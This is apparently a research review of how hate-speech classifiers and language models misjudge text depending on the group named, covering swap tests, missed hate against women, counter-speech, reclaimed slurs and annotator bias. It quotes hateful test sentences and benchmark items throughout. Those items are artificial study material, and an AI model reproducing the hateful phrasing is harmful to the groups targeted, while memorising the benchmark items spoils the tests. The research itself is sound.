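The shifts in Jin and colleagues' test are relative to the median of seven groups, all common targets of hate, so a negative shift for women does not show how the classifier treats women compared with men. In the second experiment of their audit of five commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues compared marginalised groups with the corresponding dominant groups. They drew up 34 pairs of neutral terms, each with one term for the marginalised group and one for the dominant group. Most groups had several terms. For example, "female", "woman" and "women" all counted toward the result for women.

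For each pair of sentences they calculated a counterfactual token fairness score:

Counterfactual score = hate score with the dominant group's term − hate score with the marginalised group's term

A negative counterfactual score means the service rates the sentence as more hateful when it names the marginalised group. For example, a sentence that scores 0.30 with "straight" and 0.54 with "gay" has a counterfactual score of −0.24.

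The researchers built 25,738 sentence pairs from the templates of Dixon and colleagues and another 9,190 by replacing identity terms in real posts from HateXplain. The templates are simple enough that a swap should rarely change the meaning, while the posts show whether the effect also occurs in text people wrote themselves.

Terms for most marginalised groups raised the hate score, though often only slightly. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people had the strongest effect, raising the score in every sample and for all five services. The size of the effect depended heavily on the term used, with an average counterfactual score of −0.24 for "gay" but only −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+".

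Terms for women and Black people had fairly small effects. Terms for Latinx people usually scored lower than "white". In the real posts, Perspective and Microsoft's service gave lower scores to Asian and Latinx terms. Amazon's service had the strongest overall bias, against Muslims and Jewish people, but the effect disappeared in hateful sentences. OpenAI's service appeared the least biased.

For all the services, swapping the group named generally changed the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones. Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to the scale's upper limit. If the rest of a sentence already scores 0.95, an identity term can add at most 0.05, but it can add far more to a harmless sentence that would otherwise score 0.10. A bias toward higher scores is therefore more likely to cause false alarms about a group than to improve detection of obvious hate against it.

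HateXplain also suggests where the bias may come from. The label "hate speech" was applied to 85% of its sentences that contained one of the neutral terms for a marginalised group. A classifier trained on such data could do quite well by treating the term itself as evidence of hate.

The studies' different points of comparison may explain why the results for women and Black people look inconsistent with those of Jin and colleagues, who found a negative shift for women and a positive one for Black people. A classifier can score "women" slightly above "men" but well below "gay people" and "Muslims". It can also score "Black" only slightly above "white" if both words raise the score. Sentences about Black people would then still score higher than those about most other groups in HateCheck, which has no sentences about white people as a target group.

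A high false positive rate can have causes other than identity terms. Google's service wrongly flagged a lot of text about Muslims, so Hartmann and colleagues expected swapping the words that name Muslims to have a large effect, but it did not. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false positives.

The experiment provides little evidence about disability. HateXplain yielded only a few usable pairs, and Hartmann and colleagues report that the templates had no disability examples, although "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed" appear among the terms in Dixon and colleagues' results. The experiment therefore has no result to compare with the negative shift for disabled people in the HateCheck test.

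### The same sentences in seven systems

HateCheck covers seven groups, and the commercial audit covered eight. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, extended the method to 125 groups. They combined "all" or "some" with the name of a group, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, an incitement, such as a demand to act before it is too late. Using every combination, they produced 958,500 hateful sentences. (The paper reports 55 hateful phrases, but the total fits 54.) They added about 379,000 positive and neutral sentences, bringing the total to more than 1.3 million.

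They ran these sentences through Perspective, the OpenAI and Mistral moderation services, and four general language models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. For Perspective, they used the toxicity score rather than the identity attack score that Jin and colleagues used.

Perspective gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.51, the lowest of the seven systems. Mistral's moderation service gave them 0.94. Perspective's average also varied with the group named, although the rest of each sentence stayed the same. It was 0.51 for "woke people", 0.59 for Christians, 0.63 for Asians and 0.81 for the most severe slur against Black people. At a threshold of 0.7, the minimum recommended for Perspective, a sentence with the average score for its group would pass if it attacked Asians and be flagged if it used the slur. Not all of that difference is bias, because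 the slur is itself an added insult.

The same problem affects the averages for whole categories. The seven systems' average score was 0.82 for sexual orientation, 0.77 for gender, 0.72 for disability, 0.69 for migration and 0.58 for social class. Fasching and Lelkes conclude that the systems recognise hate more readily when it targets traditionally protected groups. But five of the eight terms for sexual orientation are slurs, as are six of the nine terms for gender. An even-handed system would probably also give these categories high averages, so the ranking is weak evidence about how the systems treat neutral names for the groups.

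The positive sentences, such as "All [group] are great people", show the effect of a name more clearly. Those without slurs scored below 0.02 on average in most systems but around 0.1 in Perspective and Mistral's moderation service. Perspective's average reached 0.26 for white nationalists and 0.60 for "stupid people", a name that is itself an insult. Mistral's service scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes infer that Perspective and Mistral's service rely heavily on which group a sentence names, while OpenAI's gives more weight to the sentiment of the whole sentence.

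The systems differed even more on positive sentences containing slurs against Black people. Claude's average scores ranged from 0.86 to nearly 1, and those of OpenAI's service from 0.02 to 0.14. A platform that switched classifiers could therefore start removing sentences it had always allowed, or the reverse, without changing its rules.

A model can give two groups the same score and still treat them differently. The four general language models returned a rating and a separate decision on whether to flag the sentence. For each group, Fasching and Lelkes estimated the rating at which a model became more likely than not to flag. For Mistral Large, this was about 0.4 for Christians and about 0.5 for Asians, so a rating between the two could lead to a flag for Christians but not for Asians. The two moderation services appeared to use the same cut-off for every group, 0.63 for Mistral's service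 and 0.40 for OpenAI's. Fasching and Lelkes left out Perspective because it provides only scores.

The study shows that classifiers disagree, but not which is right. Its 125 groups include Nazis, racists and anti-vaxxers as well as women and Muslims, and few people would want a classifier to treat "All Nazis are evil" and "All Muslims are evil" alike. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that Fasching and Lelkes are comparing the scores with human judgements, which would provide a standard for judging the classifiers. They did not test Llama Guard or HateBERT, but they recommend including HateBERT in future work.

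### Hate against women in newer language models

Differences in scores matter most when they lead to different decisions. Wang and Song studied the decisions of four language models that researchers and platforms can pay to use for labelling text: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. In September 2026 they gave each model the HateCheck sentences one at a time and asked for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason. HateCheck has 421 templates that exist in the same form for all seven groups, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, which makes 2,947 sentences.

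By the usual standard, all four models did very well. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, was above 0.95 on the full test set. To find out whether the remaining errors fell evenly, Wang and Song calculated the excess error of each group:

Δ(g) = (1/n) × Σₜ [ e(t, g) − (1/6) × Σₕ e(t, h) ]

Here e(t, g) is 1 if the model gets template t wrong for group g, and 0 otherwise. The inner sum covers the other six groups, h, and the outer sum covers all n templates. If a model misses a hateful sentence about women but catches the other six versions, the template contributes 1 to the sum for women. If it misses all seven, the template contributes 0, because the sentence is equally hard to classify whichever group it names. Wang and Song applied the formula separately to hateful and harmless templates to get an excess miss rate and an excess false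 alarm rate.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates where the verdict depended on the group | Excess misses, women (95% interval) | Excess misses, immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 points (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 points (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 points |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 points (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 points |
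| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 points (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 points |

Three of the four models missed hate against women more often than the same hate against other groups, and the gap was large for two of them. Hy4 missed 32 hateful sentences about women, or roughly 10%, compared with 1% to 2% for the other groups. Overall accuracy did not reveal these gaps. DeepSeek had the highest accuracy but the second-largest gap, and the model that treated groups most evenly, MiniMax, had the lowest balanced accuracy.

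Many of the missed sentences were blatant. Of the 32 that Hy4 missed, eight expressed strong negative emotions outright, and others described women in very negative terms, such as "Women are just so sickening." Nine used altered spellings. Hy4 tended to miss a sentence and its respelled version together, which suggests that its errors were consistent rather than random. The templates are therefore not fully independent of each other, so the true margins of error are probably somewhat wider than the table shows.

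Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) had already found in *HateCheck* that fine-tuned BERT models misclassified abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other groups. Wang and Song cite a similar finding for GPT-3.5. Other weaknesses did not recur in the four newer models. None missed significantly more hate against disabled people than against other groups, although all five classifiers in Jin and colleagues' test gave sentences about disabled people lower scores.

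### The reasons the models gave

Wang and Song next compared the models' stated reasons for different versions of the same template. They searched the reasons automatically for wording that refers to a protected group or characteristic, and for wording that either denies that the sentence attacks a group or describes the sentence as personal, with phrases such as "personal dislike" or "toward an individual".

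The models gave different reasons when only the identity term changed. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand trans people like you" hateful and described it as strong aversion toward transgender people as a group. When "women" replaced "trans people", it labelled the sentence harmless and described it as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". DeepSeek classified disdain for "these trans people" as hate speech against a protected group, but it identified no protected characteristic in the same sentence about "these women".

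This was the usual pattern for DeepSeek, GLM and Hy4. When they missed hate against women, the reasons they gave included a denial that a group was attacked or a description of the matter as personal in 56% to 73% of cases, compared with at most 7% for the versions of the same templates that they classified correctly. Wang and Song counted a template as a full contrast if the reason for the missed sentence had such wording and the reason for at least one correctly classified version referred to protected status. They found this contrast in 22 of 30 templates for Hy4, 9 of 16 for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM. MiniMax missed only two sentences about women and had no contrasts.

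Hy4's explanations for its excess misses on immigrants were of a different kind. It treated a sentence about immigrants in government ruining the country as legitimate comment on immigration policy.

Wang and Song conclude that the models apply a different concept of hate speech to women. They found that adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap, so a missing definition alone is unlikely to explain it.

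The reasons are weaker evidence about how the models reach their decisions. A language model's explanation is also generated text, and it can omit whatever determined the answer. The prompt listed the label before the reason, so the models may have been justifying a label they had already given. Part of the contrast in the reasons also follows from the labels, since a model that has labelled a sentence about women harmless can hardly then explain that it attacks women as a group. Wang and Song acknowledge that such explanations often differ from a model's internal workings, and they treat them as the model's stated criteria.

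Some of the models' other answers contradict those criteria. All four labelled "You are human garbage" and "She should be killed" as hateful, although HateCheck counts both as non-hateful because they attack an individual and not a protected group. Yet GLM labelled a threat to murder "that woman" as non-hateful, with the explanation that it targeted an individual. If GLM had applied that rule consistently, it would have labelled "She should be killed" as non-hateful too.

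The stated reasons can still matter, because a human moderator who reads that a sentence is only "personal dislike" may be more likely to leave it up.

Wang and Song tested four general language models from Chinese companies, each following a short instruction. They did not test Perspective, HateBERT or Llama Guard, which were specially trained to detect harmful text. Their results make it more plausible that the low scores for women in Jin and colleagues' test reflect a common weakness, but do not measure how many sentences about women any of the three systems would miss.

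### Short sentences and changes of meaning

Swap tests use short, simple sentences so that only the group named changes. The identity term makes up a quarter of a four-word sentence, but in a 48-word comment, the average length in Civil Comments, the other words could outweigh it. Hartmann and colleagues also found an effect from swapping the term in real posts from HateXplain, but its size varied more than in templates because it depended on the rest of the post. The average shift in templates is therefore a poor guide to the shift in any particular comment. HateCheck has also been public since 2020, so newer language models may have been trained on its sentences and do better on them than on unfamiliar text.

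The more fundamental difficulty is that these tests depend on the assumption that a swap leaves the meaning unchanged. Jin and colleagues rely on it when they expect all seven versions of a template to get the same score. Hartmann and colleagues split it into two conditions. The paired terms must be equally neutral, and neither may evoke a special association when combined with the rest of the sentence. They used mostly short, explicit sentences to reduce this risk, and they consider the assumption safer for harmless sentences than for hateful ones.

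Hateful templates can easily break the second condition. HateCheck's "[identity] belong in a zoo" insults any group, but when it names Black people it also repeats a long-standing racist comparison, so a higher score for that version could be justified. One of Fasching and Lelkes's phrases, that a group should "go back to where they came from", is a familiar attack on immigrants but makes little sense about women. A classifier that scores those two versions differently may be responding to a real difference in meaning.

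The same objection applies to part of the evidence on women. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, whereas a speaker who says "that trans person" has chosen to mention a characteristic that is usually irrelevant. A threat to murder "that trans person" therefore suggests a hateful motive more strongly than the same threat against "that woman". Likewise, "women like you" may be aimed at one person's behaviour. HateCheck labels all these versions hateful, but a reader could reasonably find the ones about women more ambiguous. The objection does not apply to "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed and which plainly attacks women as a group. Wang and Song do not separate the ambiguous templates from the clear ones, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from real differences in meaning.

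A swap test also measures how a classifier scores a particular word, so the result may not hold for the whole group. In the commercial services, the gap between "gay" and "LGBTQ+" was larger than the gaps between many groups. Swap tests can't be used on hate that names no group, such as the ToxiGen sentence about melanin.

Jigsaw's own researchers soon looked beyond templates. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a large set of real comments in which crowd workers had marked references to identity. This brought back realistic text, but also the problem that comments about different groups differ in more than the group they name.

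## What the misclassified messages contain

Swap tests show that the name of a group can raise or lower a classifier's score, but not how many of the classifier's mistakes the name causes, so several researchers have examined the misclassified texts themselves. Many of the texts wrongly flagged as hateful use the same words as hate speech, such as replies that quote it or posts with reclaimed slurs. Many of the hateful texts that classifiers missed contain no openly insulting words.

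### How Shapley values divide a score among words

The third experiment in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues began by estimating how much each word in a misclassified text had contributed to its score. They used Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. Here the words are the players and the classifier's score is the winnings. A program hides every word behind a placeholder, reveals the words one at a time and records how the score changes. The effect of a word depends on which others are already visible, so the method averages over the possible orders:

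Shapley value of a word = average over all orders of (score just after revealing the word − score just before)

Suppose a classifier scores the text "gay pride" at 0.40. It gives 0.10 with both words hidden, 0.50 with only "gay" visible and 0.06 with only "pride" visible. Revealing "gay" adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.34 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.37. Revealing "pride" changes the score by −0.04 if it comes first and −0.10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.07. The two values sum to 0.30, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.40.

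The method doesn't need access to a classifier's internals, but it needs many queries. A 20-word text has about a million combinations of hidden and visible words, so the software estimates the values from a sample of these combinations. Hartmann and colleagues analysed only the misclassified texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain, which still took more than a million queries.

The values were then averaged over clusters of similar words, such as "woman", "women" and "female". On ToxiGen, the words that contributed most to Perspective's false alarms were "terrorist", the n-word, "queer", "black" and "are". On HateXplain, "gay" contributed most, followed by a swear word and insults such as "loser" and "coward". Identity terms were also prominent for the other services. They made up 26 of the 50 words that contributed most to the false alarms of Google's service.

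Pleasant words often lowered the scores of hateful texts. "Lucky", "protect" and "greatest" contributed to Perspective's misses on ToxiGen, and "lucky" and "health" contributed to those of OpenAI's service. The words that contributed to Perspective's misses on HateXplain, such as "door" and "season", are harder to interpret.

Any wrongly flagged text must contain something that raised its score. These lists cover only the mistakes, so they do not show how often the same words appeared in texts that the service classified correctly.

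### Why the commercial services made their mistakes

Two of the researchers next read a random 5% of the errors (928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives), with the Shapley values shown on each text. They assigned each error a cause from a list based on earlier research. For example, if an otherwise neutral sentence was flagged and only the identity term had raised the score, they recorded the cause as a neutral mention of a group. The table gives the main causes as shares of each service's false positives.

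| Content of the wrongly flagged text | Perspective | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur in a non-hateful or exaggerated use | 23% | 16% | 13% | 5% | 16% |
| Description of a hateful topic without endorsement | 16% | 16% | 12% | 35% | 9% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 6% | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% |
| Profanity | 6% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
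| Dialect, such as African American English | 5% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 6% |
| Reclaimed slur | 0% | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Text that the coders considered hateful | 13% | 3% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Coders unsure | 11% | 10% | 13% | 17% | 9% |

Only 6% of Perspective's false alarms came from neutral mentions of a group, compared with 15% to 27% for the other services. Slurs were its largest single cause of false alarms. Descriptive statements accounted for 16%, the same share as Amazon's and higher than OpenAI's or Microsoft's, although Hartmann and colleagues also credit Perspective with fewer problems on such statements.

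Some of these differences come from the mix of texts. Perspective raised very few false alarms on ToxiGen, so nearly all of its false alarms in the sample must come from HateXplain, where slurs are common. Google's service flagged many harmless texts in both collections. The table also shows shares of errors rather than error rates. Counter-speech makes up 9% of the false alarms for both Perspective and Google's service, but Google's service raised far more false alarms, so it probably flagged more counter-speech.

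Reclaimed slurs are hard to distinguish from other non-hateful uses of slurs, and the coders may have put texts containing them in that larger category. The 0% for reclaimed slurs therefore does not mean that Perspective handles them well.

Implicit hate was the most common cause of misses for every service, accounting for 24% of Perspective's misses and 19% to 28% of the others'. Another 20% of Perspective's misses were hateful claims presented as plain description. In 8%, the text used positive words, and in another 8% it referred to the group by a name Perspective did not recognise. Amazon's service had the most trouble with such names, which caused 15% of its misses. Misspellings and negation, which test-set designers have often worried about, caused few misses in any service.

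The coders disagreed with some of the datasets' labels. They judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful and were unsure about another 11%. They judged 11% of its supposed misses to be harmless and were unsure about another 12%. Nearly a quarter of Perspective's apparent errors were therefore doubtful or not errors. Across all five services, the coders rejected the labels of about 11% of the misses. They disputed or doubted labels more often on ToxiGen, whose texts are partly machine-written.

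The coders' judgements are also uncertain. When they independently coded the same tenth of the sample, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.61 for false positives and 0.59 for misses. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so these values are fairly good, but the calculation left out texts that either coder had marked as unsure. Only one person coded each text in the remaining 70% of the sample. The coders also used the Shapley values displayed to them, so the two parts of the experiment do not independently confirm each other. The broad pattern is more reliable than a difference of a few percentage points between two services.

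### Negative emotion

People may write with anger or sadness when they describe discrimination or answer an insult, and also when they insult someone. Jin and colleagues tested whether classifiers confuse these kinds of messages. They used the language model GPT-4o to label each GPT-HateCheck message with its main emotion toward the target group, chosen from a list of 27. They grouped the emotions as positive, negative or ambiguous and calculated each classifier's accuracy.

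| Messages | Number | HateBERT | Perspective | Llama Guard 3-1B | Llama Guard 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, positive emotion | 811 | 91% | 95% | 94% | 98% |
| Harmless, negative emotion | 523 | 32% | 83% | 85% | 94% |
| Harmless, neither | 121 | 74% | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Hateful, negative emotion | 2,976 | 77% | 79% | 87% | 92% |

HateBERT wrongly flagged 68% of the harmless messages with negative emotion, compared with 9% of those with positive emotion. This may explain many of its false positives on messages about women, which its low scores for the word "women" could not. Perspective's false positive rate was 17% for messages with negative emotion and 5% for those with positive emotion. The larger Llama Guard, a newer model, had much lower rates, but its rate was still roughly three times as high for messages with negative emotion, at 6% compared with 2%.

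The test set helps to explain why classifiers confuse hate with negative emotion. Of the 2,983 hateful messages in the analysis, all but seven expressed a negative emotion. A rule that flagged every message with negative emotion would classify about 88% of the test set correctly, compared with 82% for Perspective. If training data has a similar pattern, a classifier can score well by learning to detect hostility or distress, but it will then wrongly flag messages from people who are upset about hate.

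People who condemn hate speech often belong to the group under attack. If a disabled person writes that it is sickening to hear disabled people called a burden, the message contains an identity term, a hateful phrase and an expression of disgust. A platform that removes flagged posts automatically might delete this reply but leave up the politely worded claim that provoked it, because the classifiers miss implicit hate more often than other kinds. The target group would then lose both protection from the claim and the chance to answer it.

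Emotion could also make classification results differ between groups, even if identity terms had no effect. Among the harmless messages, love was prominent in those about gay people, pride and approval in those about trans people, and sadness in those about Black people. A classifier that is more likely to flag sad messages would therefore flag more harmless messages about Black people. Jin and colleagues do not report accuracy by emotion within each group, so the size of this effect is unknown.

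The errors may also have causes other than emotion. Messages that express disapproval of hate often repeat it, and the repeated words may raise the score. The labels are also imperfect, since GPT-4o may have treated anger at discrimination as anger at the group. Among harmless messages, Perspective and both versions of Llama Guard were least accurate on those with neither a positive nor a negative emotion. The larger Llama Guard flagged 22% of these, though there were only 121 such messages.

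### Counter-speech that repeats the hate

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used several classifiers to test pairs of hateful statements and replies written by experts. The title refers to the distinction philosophers make between using words and mentioning them. A person who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses the phrase, while someone who replies that this charge comes from medieval stereotypes only mentions it.

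| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, identity attack | 21% | 33% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20% | 37% |
| Perspective, insult | 4% | 61% |
| HateBERT, fine-tuned on ToxiGen | 24% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

This version of HateBERT flagged 24% of the replies and 22% of the hateful statements, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. Perspective did distinguish them, but it flagged about one reply in five. Its insult score produced few false alarms but missed most of the hateful statements. The margins of error are wide, at around eight percentage points for the false alarm rate of Perspective's identity attack score.

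GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29% of the replies to hate that put the hateful words in quotation marks, compared with 7% of the other replies. The percentages imply that only about seven replies had quotation marks, so the size of this gap is very uncertain.

Gligorić and colleagues also compared target groups, but only for the GPT models. GPT-4 flagged 12% of the replies to hate against Jewish people and 9% for people of colour, compared with about 1% for women and migrants. The researchers suggest that the models treat the mere mention of some groups as unacceptable. However, the replies differed in content from group to group, and some may have repeated harsher claims than others.

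A result from Wang and Song supports this second explanation. MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of 173 HateCheck sentences that quote hate in order to challenge it, and those errors were spread evenly across the groups. Its stated reasons mentioned the quotation but still cited the derogatory phrase as grounds for the flag. A classifier may be equally bad at recognising counter-speech for every group when the sentences are alike. In practice, more counter-speech would still be wrongly flagged for groups that attract more hate, because there is more of it to answer.

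### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify than quotations because the text may give no sign that the speaker is not hostile. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) studied 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which target Black people, women and gay men. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post's use of the slur as reclaimed or derogatory. They were told to assume that the author belonged to their community. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

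None of the nine systems agreed well with the annotators. Over all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Labeling every post "reclaimed" would have been right for 59% of them, and neither Perspective nor Llama Guard 3-8B was more accurate than that. The results were best for the slur against women and worst for the n-word, on which both systems agreed with the annotators less than chance would predict.

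Llama Guard flagged many reclaimed uses of the n-word and of the slur against gay men, and usually put them in the same hate category as derogatory uses. Chance and Chang argue that its written policy does not require this, because a reclaimed slur does not demean anyone.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers. The annotators could assume that the author belonged to the community, while Perspective and Llama Guard had only the post. The study also counted every Llama Guard flag as labelling the slur derogatory, although other content in the post could have caused the flag. On a platform that used these classifiers, people who use these words about themselves would still have their posts flagged.

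Language models can still misjudge a message when it contains clues to its author's identity. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) turned tweets by non-binary users into 109 templates and inserted different LGBTQ+ slurs. Transgender and non-binary annotators judged how harmful each version would be if it came from an author inside or outside the targeted group. The language models did worst on texts with signs that the author belonged to the group, with F1 scores no higher than 0.24.

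Two features of the study make this result look worse. Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that another toxicity classifier, Detoxify, had already scored as highly toxic, so the sample consists of texts likely to cause false alarms. Few texts by members of the group are likely to be harmful, which also lowers precision and therefore F1.

Other in-group language can cause the same problem. On *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, the version of HateBERT fine-tuned on ToxiGen gave its highest toxicity scores to examples with reclaimed slurs and to some other slang terms. *SLAyiNG* suggests that the classifier may read the ordinary, insulting meaning into words used as praise.

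Jin and colleagues found a more favourable result for Perspective, which tended to give reclaimed slurs in GPT-HateCheck high toxicity scores but low identity attack scores. These test messages are easier to classify than real posts. For instance, one message in this category is a person's statement that they love being a proud trans individual, which contains no slur. The identity attack score performed poorly on the real posts that Chance and Chang collected, even with a threshold of 0.7.

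### False alarms when every group has the same sentences

Reclaimed slurs can also distort comparisons between groups. HateCheck has 132 templates that do not exist in the same form for all seven groups. Of these, 81 test reclaimed slurs and 30 test harmless words that look or sound like slurs. A classifier that flags these texts as hateful will appear biased against the groups whose test cases include them.

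Wang and Song found that this accounted for most of the differences in false positive rates among their four language models. Eight of GLM-5.3-Flash's 13 false alarms on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. False alarms on sentences about gay people also came largely from reclaimed slurs and lookalike words. When Wang and Song compared only the templates that all seven groups share, most of the gaps shrank toward zero, but the higher miss rates for women remained.

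GLM's remaining gap for Black people is 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. The test has only 96 harmless templates, so this gap amounts to three or four sentences, and gaps of a few points in the other models could easily go undetected.

The larger gap on the full test set is poor evidence that GLM reacts to the word "Black", because the sentences differed in other ways too. It is better evidence of a burden on Black users, since some of them use reclaimed slurs when they write. Removing the sentences with reclaimed slurs makes the comparison between identity terms fair, but it also removes speech that moderation is likely to suppress.

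The finding is compatible with the higher scores that older classifiers gave to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, because a higher score causes a false alarm only if it crosses the threshold. In addition, most of the templates used to calculate the average shifts in score were hateful, so those averages are weak evidence about harmless sentences.

Wang and Song's newer language models may also be better at reading a whole sentence than Perspective or HateBERT. Neutral mentions of a group caused 27% of the false alarms that Hartmann and colleagues examined for Microsoft and 20% for Amazon, so in some older services the shifts in score clearly did cross the threshold. For Perspective the share was 6%, which suggests that its higher scores for some identity terms seldom cause a false alarm by themselves, though they could in combination with a slur, a quotation or an angry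 tone. Someone could find out how often the identity term alone changes Perspective's decision by using Jin and colleagues' HateCheck scores to count the harmless templates whose versions fall on both sides of the threshold.

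## Whether unfavourable group stereotypes predict classifier errors

Most classifiers learn from labels that people supply. If those people take hate against one group more seriously than hate against another, a classifier trained on their labels may reproduce the difference. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in three studies, which cover individual annotators, a large labelled corpus and classifiers trained on that corpus. They scored groups for warmth and competence to see whether unfavourable stereotypes predict more errors.

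The classifiers raised more false alarms about groups stereotyped as colder or less competent, but their misses followed no consistent pattern. The evidence that stereotypes cause the false alarms is much weaker than the evidence that the two are correlated.

### Annotators' views and the labels they give

For the first study, Davani and colleagues recruited 1,228 American adults and kept the 857 who passed a check that they understood the definition of hate speech. About half were Democrats and half Republicans. Participants used 8-point scales to rate a typical member of each of eight groups: women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people. The warmth score combined ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness, while the competence score used only the rating of intelligence.

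The participants then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, as hateful or not. The researchers chose posts on which trained annotators had disagreed, which left more room for personal views to affect the labels.

Participants who saw a group as more competent labelled slightly more posts about it as hateful, with an increase of about 3% for each point on the competence scale, which ran from 1 to 8. The increase over the whole scale is about 23%, so someone who would label three of the seven posts hateful if they rated the group 1 would label fewer than four if they rated it 8. Perceived warmth made no significant difference.

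Participants also disagreed less with others about groups they saw as more competent. The paper reports 25% higher odds of disagreement for each point of competence lost, but its coefficient of −0.29 implies 34%; 25% is the fall in the odds for each point gained. More seriously, the printed formula for a participant's disagreement counts the people who agreed with that participant. If the calculation followed this formula, the finding would be reversed. The rest of the paper treats the measure as disagreement, so the mistake is probably only in the write-up.

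It is also unclear whether perceived competence matters in itself or reflects a generally favourable view of a group. Across the eight groups, average ratings for warmth and competence correlate at about 0.91, and communists rank last on both. A participant's rating of a group's intelligence could also reflect politics or prejudice.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured prejudice directly and found a much stronger association. They had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and complete a questionnaire on racist beliefs. Those with higher scores on the questionnaire rated anti-Black posts as less racist (correlation −0.57) and harmless posts in African American English as slightly more racist (correlation 0.09). In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, people with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist.

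Labels can depend on the combination of annotator and target. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analysed 135,556 labels that 8,472 people had given to posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. For each target, they counted how often annotators with a given characteristic gave a post a more severe or a milder label than its other annotators did, and found widespread differences. Language models told to answer as a person with a given background were also biased, but differently from the people they imitated.

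Recent work warns against assuming that annotators from the same demographic group agree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that labels averaged over a community hide disagreement within it, especially about slurs. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) compares the cues that go with higher hate ratings among white annotators and annotators of colour, and cautions that any differences are not fixed traits of racial groups.

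Averages can also hide differences between groups. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) simulates crowdsourced moderation, using a statistical model to fill in missing decisions. The model matched each group's overall removal rate to within about one percentage point, but on the most toxic comments it shrank the gaps between groups to roughly half their observed size, and the researchers had to recalibrate it.

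### Measuring stereotypes from word use

For their second study, Davani and colleagues replaced the survey with word embeddings. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. The researchers used embeddings trained on English Wikipedia, together with published lists of 192 competence words and 184 warmth words. They scored each group word as follows:

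Competence(g) = (1/n) × Σ cos(vector of g, vector of w)

The sum covers all n words w in the competence list. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the list had only three words, with cosines of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.03, the group word's competence score would be their average, 0.16. The warmth score is calculated the same way. Across 63 group words, competence ranged from −0.03 to 0.22 (for "man") and warmth from 0.01 to 0.19 (for "elder").

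The researchers compared these scores with the labels in the Gab Hate Corpus, for which at least three of 18 trained research assistants labelled each of 27,665 posts. Among the 5,535 posts that mention a group, annotators disagreed less about those mentioning groups with higher warmth or competence scores. A rise of one standard deviation in competence, about 0.04, was associated with roughly 19% lower odds of disagreement and 27% lower odds that the majority called the post hateful. Both results held after the researchers controlled for how often each group appears.

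The result for hate labels is the opposite of the first study's, in which participants applied the label more often to posts about groups they saw as competent. Davani and colleagues suggest that the assistants, who were mostly young, educated and liberal, had learned in training to look out for hate against marginalised groups. They also offer a simpler explanation: Gab users may post more hate about the groups with low scores. In that case, the labels reflect the posts and provide little evidence about the annotators' stereotypes.

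The survey and the embeddings also seem to measure different things. The paper's supplement gives both sets of scores for the eight groups in the survey, and the correlation between them is −0.07 for competence and 0.09 for warmth. Eight groups are too few for a precise estimate, but these correlations give no evidence that the embeddings capture what the participants thought. For example, participants rated Jews as the most competent of the eight groups, but the embedding score for "Jewish" is among the lower ones.

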